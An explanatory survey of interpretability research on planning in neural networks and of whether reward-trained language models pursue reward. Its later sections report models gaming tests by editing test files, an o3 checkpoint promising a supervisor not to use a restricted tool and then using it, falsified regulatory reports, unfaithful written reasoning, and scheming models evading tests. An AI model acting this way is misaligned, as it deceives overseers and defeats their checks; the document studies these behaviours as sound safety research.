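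Finding information about the future inside a network is the easiest part of showing that it plans, and people often read too much into it. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal state. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. A model continuing "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but it isn't planning if it would have written "is" without that representation.

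### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Claude to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

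To trace the computation, the researchers trained a replacement model that approximates parts of Claude with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They worked out which features led to "rabbit", then tested the result on Claude itself by suppressing or strengthening those features. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

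The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features fed into others that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing the "rabbit" features produced wording that suited "habit" instead. When "rabbit" or "green" was injected into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. In the carrot couplet, such changes worked only at the line break.

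This is good evidence that Claude plans and that it represents more than one candidate word. The evidence that it evaluates the candidates is weaker. The sound of the first line strengthens words that rhyme with it, which filters the candidates, but the experiments don't show Claude working out a line for each candidate and comparing the lines. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack the features that would show the plan.

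### How planning changes with scale

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, so later researchers used open models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged a model's internal state over many lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages to the model's state at a single token. Given a first line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" before the change and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after it.

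Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion weights, and stronger in larger and instruction-tuned ones.

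That conclusion is too strong, at least for whole lines. In most of the models, the change had a pronounced effect only when it was made at the last word of the first line. Altering a model's representation of "wing" at that point is hard to distinguish from giving it a different word to rhyme with. An effect at the line break would be stronger evidence of planning.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. At the line break, probes could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced each model's internal state at that point with its state from a prompt with a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme with any regularity, in up to 63% of its completions. The replacement had little or no effect on the other models, although probes could predict the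 rhyme in several of them.

In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the rhyming word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. When only what those five heads passed along was changed, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is large.

A model can rhyme without planning the rhyme at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that Alibaba's Qwen-3 models start the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound to match. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model towards another rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier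 to reach.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. A model writing a phrase such as "in the night" prepares the last word over a couple of tokens, so it could pass Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found features that seem to prepare the last word this way in a minority of couplets, mostly in larger models.

In tests on Qwen-3 models, the clearest case of planning looked only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-weight model got most of the "an" cases right. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-weight models often failed, but making the same kind of feature five times as active greatly improved their answers. These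 two models therefore had part of the mechanism, but its effect was too weak.

Pretraining already rewards predicting "an" correctly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because they must continue from their own earlier choices, which they don't do in pretraining. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis.

### Routes in a Sokoban player

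Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward, with no built-in model of the rules or built-in planning procedure. The network is recurrent, not a transformer. It runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state forward, so it can reuse the same weights for repeated steps.

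Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict these directions.

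Together, the predicted directions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predicted routes became more accurate, which is consistent with the network using the time to improve them.

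To test whether the routes affect the network's behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct move to the start of the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer. The equivalent change for boxes worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Random changes of similar size worked in only about 30% of trials for the player and at most 32% for boxes.

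The evidence that the network evaluates its routes was weaker because it came from looking at examples. Later work on the same type of network supplied much of the missing evidence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found plans that predict moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network extra computing time, and showed that training encourages this.

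*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained how the network builds and rejects routes. Parts of its internal state, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Repeated patterns of weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same weights pass them back along the route until it fades, so another route can replace it. When two routes start from the same box, their channels inhibit each other and the slightly stronger one wins. Removing the weights behind this competition left both routes active.

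Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 41%, while doing the same to the 37 channels that don't hold routes cut it by 11%. Strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a human-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

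"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal state for the h4 square should affect its choice of first move.

For each puzzle, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's internal state for one square from the changed position into its processing of the original. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Doing it to the most influential of the 61 squares without an obvious role would have lowered that probability only to about 37%.

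One attention head carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In over 10% of the puzzles, cutting that connection reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than four. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

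Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that had two almost equally good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, which suggests that it compares the two lines. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move. The mechanism varied a lot with the pattern of moves, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

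Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that each layer of the network would choose and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles, but 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and the late layers shift towards safe moves. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

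Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the failed puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the network chose. So the network could evaluate the two results correctly, but its choice of move didn't follow the evaluation. (To get these ratings, the researchers had to run the network again on each new position, so the original pass may never have computed them.)

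The failures of Leela's network on these puzzles probably come from a bias toward safe moves, which worked well in ordinary games. The training objective doesn't explain them, because it trains the network to match the choices of Leela's search program, and on these puzzles that program would have put 93% of the weight on the correct move.

### Heuristics, and networks that learn to search

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and it played at a level arguably close to a grandmaster's with no search program attached. This shows that a network can play well without an external search program. It doesn't establish that strong play needs no search, as a well-known argument claims. Jenner and colleagues note that the transformer's design and strength resemble those of Leela's network, so it may have learned to look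 ahead as well. It may equally rely on stored results from Stockfish's searches, and we can't tell which from its playing strength.

The evidence of heuristics is clearer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that plans rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 by two methods at once. One produces a rough estimate, near 92. The other uses a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. A single model can evidently plan in one task and rely on stored shortcuts in another.

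Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether transformers learn to search by training them on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The task was to determine whether one point can be reached from another. With suitable training examples, small transformers learned a procedure for this. The network keeps, for every point at once, a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets into larger ones, so the number of points a set can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers.

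The task became harder for the networks to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for a similar task. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which any two connected points are at most 3^L links apart, which is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards an exact procedure, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When the researchers kept the training examples within the limit, ordinary transformers learned the exact procedure too.

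This makes the failures look less like a general inability to learn search. If a network can't solve most of its training problems exactly, it does better with a rough rule, so what it learns depends on how hard the examples are for a network of its depth. Language models train on text that nobody has sorted by difficulty in this way, so they could plausibly learn a mixture of procedures and shortcuts.

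### Search in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can search across many forward passes. To factor 8633, for example, it can write that dividing by 83 leaves a remainder of 1, then try 89 and find that 89 × 97 = 8633. Later passes can read both attempts and their results. Writing also lets the model carry out more dependent steps than fit into one pass.

Training on reward can strengthen this behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues, citing the AI researcher François Chollet, describe a reasoning model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Training on answers that a program can check makes the successful chains more probable. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which was trained largely this way and corrects its own mistakes partway through an answer.

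If a separate program collects a thousand answers from a model and keeps the best one, the program is carrying out the search, but when the model itself tries 83, rejects it and moves on to 89, the network and its text carry out the search together.

A search that a model writes out is easier to inspect and test than one hidden in its activations. For example, while a model is factoring 8633 in writing, someone can edit the text to claim that 83 divides it exactly. If the model then stops and answers 83, it was relying on the written claim, but if it still answers 89 and 97, something else determined its answer.

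Sometimes a model's answer does not come from the reasoning it writes out. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The models probably settled on the answer first and then wrote reasoning that led up to it, much as Claude wrote a line of verse that led up to "rabbit". Claude also misdescribed its own arithmetic when asked how it had added 36 and 59, giving the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

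Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a good search either. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers trained only for this task still had difficulty with larger graphs when they wrote out their steps. The result is weak evidence about far larger models with extensive training in reasoning.

### Has anyone found an objective?

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a mesa-optimiser must search through options, guided by an explicitly represented objective. The experiments have found plans more often than evaluations of options, and such evaluations more often than anything that qualifies as an objective.

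| Case | Plan found? | Evaluation found? | Objective that someone could read or change? | Mesa-optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Partly: the rhyme strengthens some candidates | Only the planned word and the rhyme | Not shown |
| "An accountant" in Qwen-3 14B | Yes, one word ahead | No | Only the planned word | No |
| Sokoban network | Yes, whole routes | Yes: blocked routes fade and stronger ones win | Partly: targets and route strengths | The best candidate |
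| Leela's network alone | Yes, in hard puzzles | Partly: it seems to weigh two lines | A preference for safety, but not the aim of winning | Possible |
| Small transformers on graphs | No: sets of reachable points | No | No | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes, in the text | Yes, when the model checks its attempts | Often stated in the prompt | Plausible, for model and text together |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that the Sokoban network shows conclusively that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist. They compare the strength of a route's activation to a learned value, because this strength spreads back from targets and obstacles and determines which of the competing routes the network takes. This value differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The activations don't encode a route's length, and the network tends to choose short routes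 only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

The search part of the argument is convincing, but the objective is harder to identify. The objective of getting boxes onto targets seems to be spread over the weights that start routes at targets and those that stop them at walls. The interventions changed which route the network took, but they didn't make it pursue a different result, such as keeping the boxes off the targets, and it isn't obvious which numbers would have to change to do that. The objection that the small regression networks can't adopt a new objective applies here too, but less strongly, because this network does choose between alternatives.

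When a capable model reasons in writing, changing the prompt from "find the factors" to "find a number that isn't a factor" changes what it searches for. But that objective comes from the user and lasts only as long as the task. An objective that the model brought to every task would have to be in its weights, and none of these experiments on language models found one. The plans they found in Claude and the open models were for a word or a rhyme, at most a line ahead.

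## Whether models trained on reward pursue the reward

If a language model brought its own objective to every task, its training reward would be an obvious candidate. For a model trained on reward, reading (c) of "it only minimises its loss" becomes the claim that the model pursues a high score. Unlike pretraining, training on reward scores text that the model writes itself.

### How reward changes the weights

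Most training on reward uses policy gradients. The model writes an attempt by drawing tokens according to its own probabilities, the grader returns a reward, and training changes the weights:

change in weights = step size × reward × slope of ln p(attempt) with respect to the weights

A positive reward makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. (Developers usually subtract an average reward first, so a below-average attempt counts as negative.)

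If the model samples a token and gets a reward of 1, the weights change exactly as they would in pretraining if that token came next in the text. But here the model chose the token, so if it had sampled a different one and got the same reward, training would have made that one more likely instead. Training can't directly reinforce a token that the model never samples, because that token never gets a reward.

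An attempt usually has many tokens. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1; the lower it is, the less later rewards count. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, so with γ at 1 every token in an attempt has the same return. If a 1,000-token solution passes its tests, the update pushes up the probability of all 1,000 tokens, including any false start that the model later corrected. It takes many attempts for the updates to favour the tokens that helped over the ones that didn't.

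In the earlier example, training on fixed text kept the model's odds of writing A or B at 50/50. If a grader instead gave one point to passages with A and none to passages with B, odds of 90/10 would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and training would keep pushing the model towards A. So training on reward teaches a model to steer its output. This doesn't show that the model steers for the sake of the reward, because the reward enters the update only as a multiplier. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded tokens, whether that was an attempt to do the task, a habit, or a guess about the grader.

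### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network can learn to earn a reward without learning to pursue what the reward was for. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

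The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent stops doing anything sensible. Further experiments suggested that "move right" described what the agent had learned better than "move to the wall".

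*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its results suggest that the coin had little effect on the agent's behaviour. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that randomly alternated between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

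The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for using keys to open chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worthless.

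More varied training largely fixed the coin agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

These agents are clear counterexamples to the idea that training on reward, by definition, produces a network that pursues reward. But they received only the pixels of a game as input, and probably had no concept of reward. A language model learns about reward, graders and AI training from text before its training on reward begins.

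### Turner's argument

In 2022, Alex Turner made the best-known argument that trained agents do not generally optimise for reward. In his example, when someone eats pizza with friends, a burst of reward in the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, so unless the person was already thinking about reward, there is no reward-focused thought to strengthen.

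Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that although training selects for high reward, it favours such agents no more than agents that seek anything else that always accompanies reward. In the mazes where every door was red, for instance, an agent seeking reward would have done no better than one seeking doors or red things.

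Certain learning methods provably find the policy with the highest possible reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A person who learned that way would have to travel across the world to take cocaine if that was the most rewarding thing available. Real agents don't explore so thoroughly, and an agent that already cares about tidying up has a reason not to. It could foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button again, so less tidying would get done.

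One reply is that the learned algorithm may pursue reward even if the training rule doesn't refer to pursuing anything. Suppose the left of two buttons usually pays out. A network with no input learns to press it, and keeps pressing it if the payout moves to the right button after the weights are frozen. A recurrent network that receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained by the same method on games where the payout moves, switches buttons after a few failures without any change to its weights.

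Suppose a network trained with policy gradients chooses between two buttons. The good one gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that they have swapped start at 1 to 99. Each failure on the button that was good is four times as likely if they have swapped, so by Bayes' rule the odds rise to 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four. A network that has learned to play well will therefore switch after the fourth. This shows that policy gradients can produce a system whose behaviour tracks reward. It's less clear that the network has any goal, since a fixed rule to switch after four failures would produce the same behaviour.

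The other main reply is that, among models that understand their training, one that aims to satisfy the grader will outscore one that aims to do the task whenever the two goals conflict. For instance, if a unit test accepts only a wrong answer, only the first model will reliably pass it. Gradient descent should therefore favour aiming to satisfy the grader, provided the model sometimes tries it. Turner's supporters can answer that a model may learn to aim at the task before it encounters such a test, and then avoid exploring further. This answer works only if the reward matches the task closely during most of training, and graders for difficult tasks are rarely that good.

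### What Turner changed

Turner has since conceded part of this. In 2022, Turner assumed that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knew what reward was. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner accepts that this doesn't apply to language models, which learn the concept in pretraining, and considers reward optimisation more likely than it seemed in 2022. Models may also have learned from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and come to behave accordingly. Developers could probably also produce a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by asking for one.

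Turner still expects that reward-seeking won't arise spontaneously, and made a testable forecast. The forecast would be wrong if ordinary training on reward produced a model that chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to interfere with the reward signal.

Turner thinks "reward hacking" doesn't count against this forecast, because the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model that writes the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to satisfy the tests. Nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is of this kind. The other kind is pursuing the reward itself, as when a model overwrites its reward function. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and by Turner's count Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

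Several readers of the essay weren't sure how much this distinction matters. One thought that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where the "task" is closer to what the reward measures than to what people meant. Such a model might never tamper with its reward and still cause much of the trouble that people feared from reward optimisers. Another reader pointed out that a model in use may have no reward number to overwrite.

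Turner also observed that nobody knew how to test reliably whether a model chose an action because it would be rewarded. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely, imitating what it has read about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

### Why different motives can score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model* (2025) explains why behaviour in training is weak evidence about motives. It treats a network as containing many patterns of computation, each of which makes certain actions more likely. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which motives will gain influence, one works out what actions each would cause and how training would respond.

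Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing ten tests, one of which mistakenly accepts only an incorrect answer, and the model can tell which answer each test accepts.

| Motive | Tests passed | Why it passes the faulty test | Likely behaviour when nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers intend | 9 | It doesn't | Writes correct code |
| Get reward | 10 | Passing raises the reward | Uncertain: it may act as though a grader were present |
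| Gain long-term power | 10 | A low score might lead training to change the model | Pursues power when that looks safe |
| A collection of habits, including "match the tests" | 10 | Habit | Depends on the habits |

Training on this task discourages the motive that the developers wanted and can't distinguish among the other three, which include reward-seeking and scheming. Deceptive alignment is an example of scheming.

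Whether training produces a reward-seeker or a schemer depends on factors such as what the model was like after pretraining and which motives are simpler to encode. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs some extra reasoning, namely that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that reasoning in training, it might lose it and become a plain reward-seeker. On the other hand, many different long-term goals could motivate scheming. This is the counting argument again, and it has the same difficulties here. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to have exactly the best-scoring motives, because training never optimises behaviour that far.

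*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to predict when reward-seeking should beat a collection of habits. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if reasoning about reward gives better results from the start or improves quickly enough to catch up. With many environments, the outcome depends on how well each kind of reasoning carries over between them. Suppose a success strengthens reasoning about the grader by one unit in the environment where it happened and by a tenth of a unit in every other. With 100 environments and one success in each, that reasoning gains 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 units in every environment, while a habit that works in only one environment gains 1 unit there.

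The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is awkward because more varied training also corrected the coin agent's behaviour. One of the model's assumptions is that getting better at the task itself doesn't help the AI being trained reason about reward. Nobody has yet checked the model's predictions against real training runs.

### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

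A test of reward-seeking has to separate motives that produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment. The researchers changed what a model believes about its grader, because a model that acts on such beliefs should behave differently when they change.

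Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because models often suspect a test. In one case a model sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward this. The researchers instead trained models on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, that presented the preference as fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each party. These described what the party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

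Teaching a model one belief about what the grader rewards isn't enough to show whether it pursues the reward. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference when it learned that EU law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law.

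The researchers therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The result is:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, other party prefers the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f)

where f is a feature of the output, such as comprehensions, and "rate" is how often it appears. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0 even if it always writes loops. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the other party.

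To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please, and the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points against users. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing habit was the least firmly learned. That's plausible, but the check still passed only in part.

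A better check used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Both had learned to get reward on coding tasks by editing the files that contained the tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking more readily. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit them.

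### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from an o3 training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Over training, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three parties, while preferences between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps in those pairs should have grown too.

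Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish some code. To get the permission it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

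| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Rates near 0% can't fall much and rates near 100% can't rise much, so for coding style the researchers compared log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)). On that scale, the gaps in the table are about 0.7 and 4.2. In a second task, where a model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the earlier checkpoint and large for the late one.

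The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% isn't a result of the documents teaching it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. In one transcript from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to promise and then use the tool anyway.

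This is fairly good evidence against one sceptical explanation. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a dispute about Anthropic's Claude Opus, one side attributes the model's apparent drive for success to "an overpowering urge" instead of a goal such as satisfying a judge. An urge to finish tasks could explain why the late o3 checkpoint broke 87% of its promises, but it can't easily explain why the rate fell to 9% when only the two parties' preferences were swapped. These results come from o3, though, so they don't settle what drives Claude.

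It is also the kind of evidence Turner said was missing, since it tests why a model acts without relying on the model's own account. This doesn't contradict Turner's forecast, because none of these models had to tamper with a reward signal to side with the grader. But the o3 result is evidence against a stronger view that people sometimes draw from Turner's essay, that training on reward leaves a model indifferent to what gets rewarded.

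### How far the evidence goes

The o3 evidence comes from one training run of one model, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model gets, so the 87% is not a rate for the o3 that people used. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and Broken Promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on exercises in a realistic coding environment and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why it varied. Models recalled the planted beliefs less often in some settings, so a small gap could mean either that the model did little reward-seeking or that it didn't recall the belief.

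Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief. The researchers found no good alternative explanation for the trend, but they didn't broadly compare the models before and after fine-tuning. They usually trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with heavily overlapping documents, the rates stayed between 82% and 86%, so chance differences between fine-tuning runs probably don't explain a gap of 78 points.

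There is some supporting evidence from other models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the model's internal state away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These results show that models represent graders and that the representation can affect what they do, but not whom a model would side with in a conflict.

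The test doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to another goal. A schemer that wants to avoid modification would also do whatever it thought the grader rewarded, and would produce the same gap. The gap therefore doesn't support the view, held by some people who saw o3's reasoning, that it was less worrying because the model was "just" after reward in the current task.

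Even so, the results show that pursuing the training signal, as in reading (c), is one inner objective that a network trained on reward can acquire, to varying degrees. Similar methods produced an agent that ran past its coin, an early o3 checkpoint that largely ignored the grader, and a late one that mostly did what it thought the grader would reward. Finding out whether a particular model has acquired this objective requires testing that model, because neither the word "reward" in the method's name nor Turner's argument settles the question.

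### Why a reward-seeker wouldn't be safe

A model that pursues its training signal can be unreliable even though its objective matches the one it was trained on. If its grader is faulty, it will aim for what looks correct, like the diamond-making system in Turner's example, and without a grader its behaviour is hard to predict. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty was rewarded, so a developer who saw only those runs would have thought it trustworthy.

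The fix for the coin agent may not work on a model that seeks reward. Moving the coin created levels in which running right and getting the coin led to different rewards. No training level can separate seeking reward from getting it, because a reward-seeking model pursues whatever is rewarded. If developers punish the model for breaking promises, it may become honest, or it may learn only that this grader checks promises.

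Redwood Research also describes "honest tests" for catching a model that pursues reward, in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows that developers may then decide not to release it. But the model has to believe the offer, and a model trained against such tests might learn to distrust them. Worse, removing models that accept could leave ones that care about being released and are patient enough to refuse.

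A reward-seeker is in some ways safer than a schemer. If developers use one copy to watch another, the watcher has good reason to report misbehaviour, because it earns reward for reporting and gains nothing from the other copy's success. This holds only while developers can recognise misbehaviour once the watcher points it out. Redwood Research also thinks that the danger of a model seizing power depends on how long the model believes its current episode lasts. A model that expects its reward after a single short task has no time to seize power, but one that treats its whole deployment as one episode might have time.

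We don't yet know whether reward-seekers are harder to align than other models. This is the first problem in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the group that ran the o3 experiments. According to the list, the case for expecting difficulty is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to do something else later.
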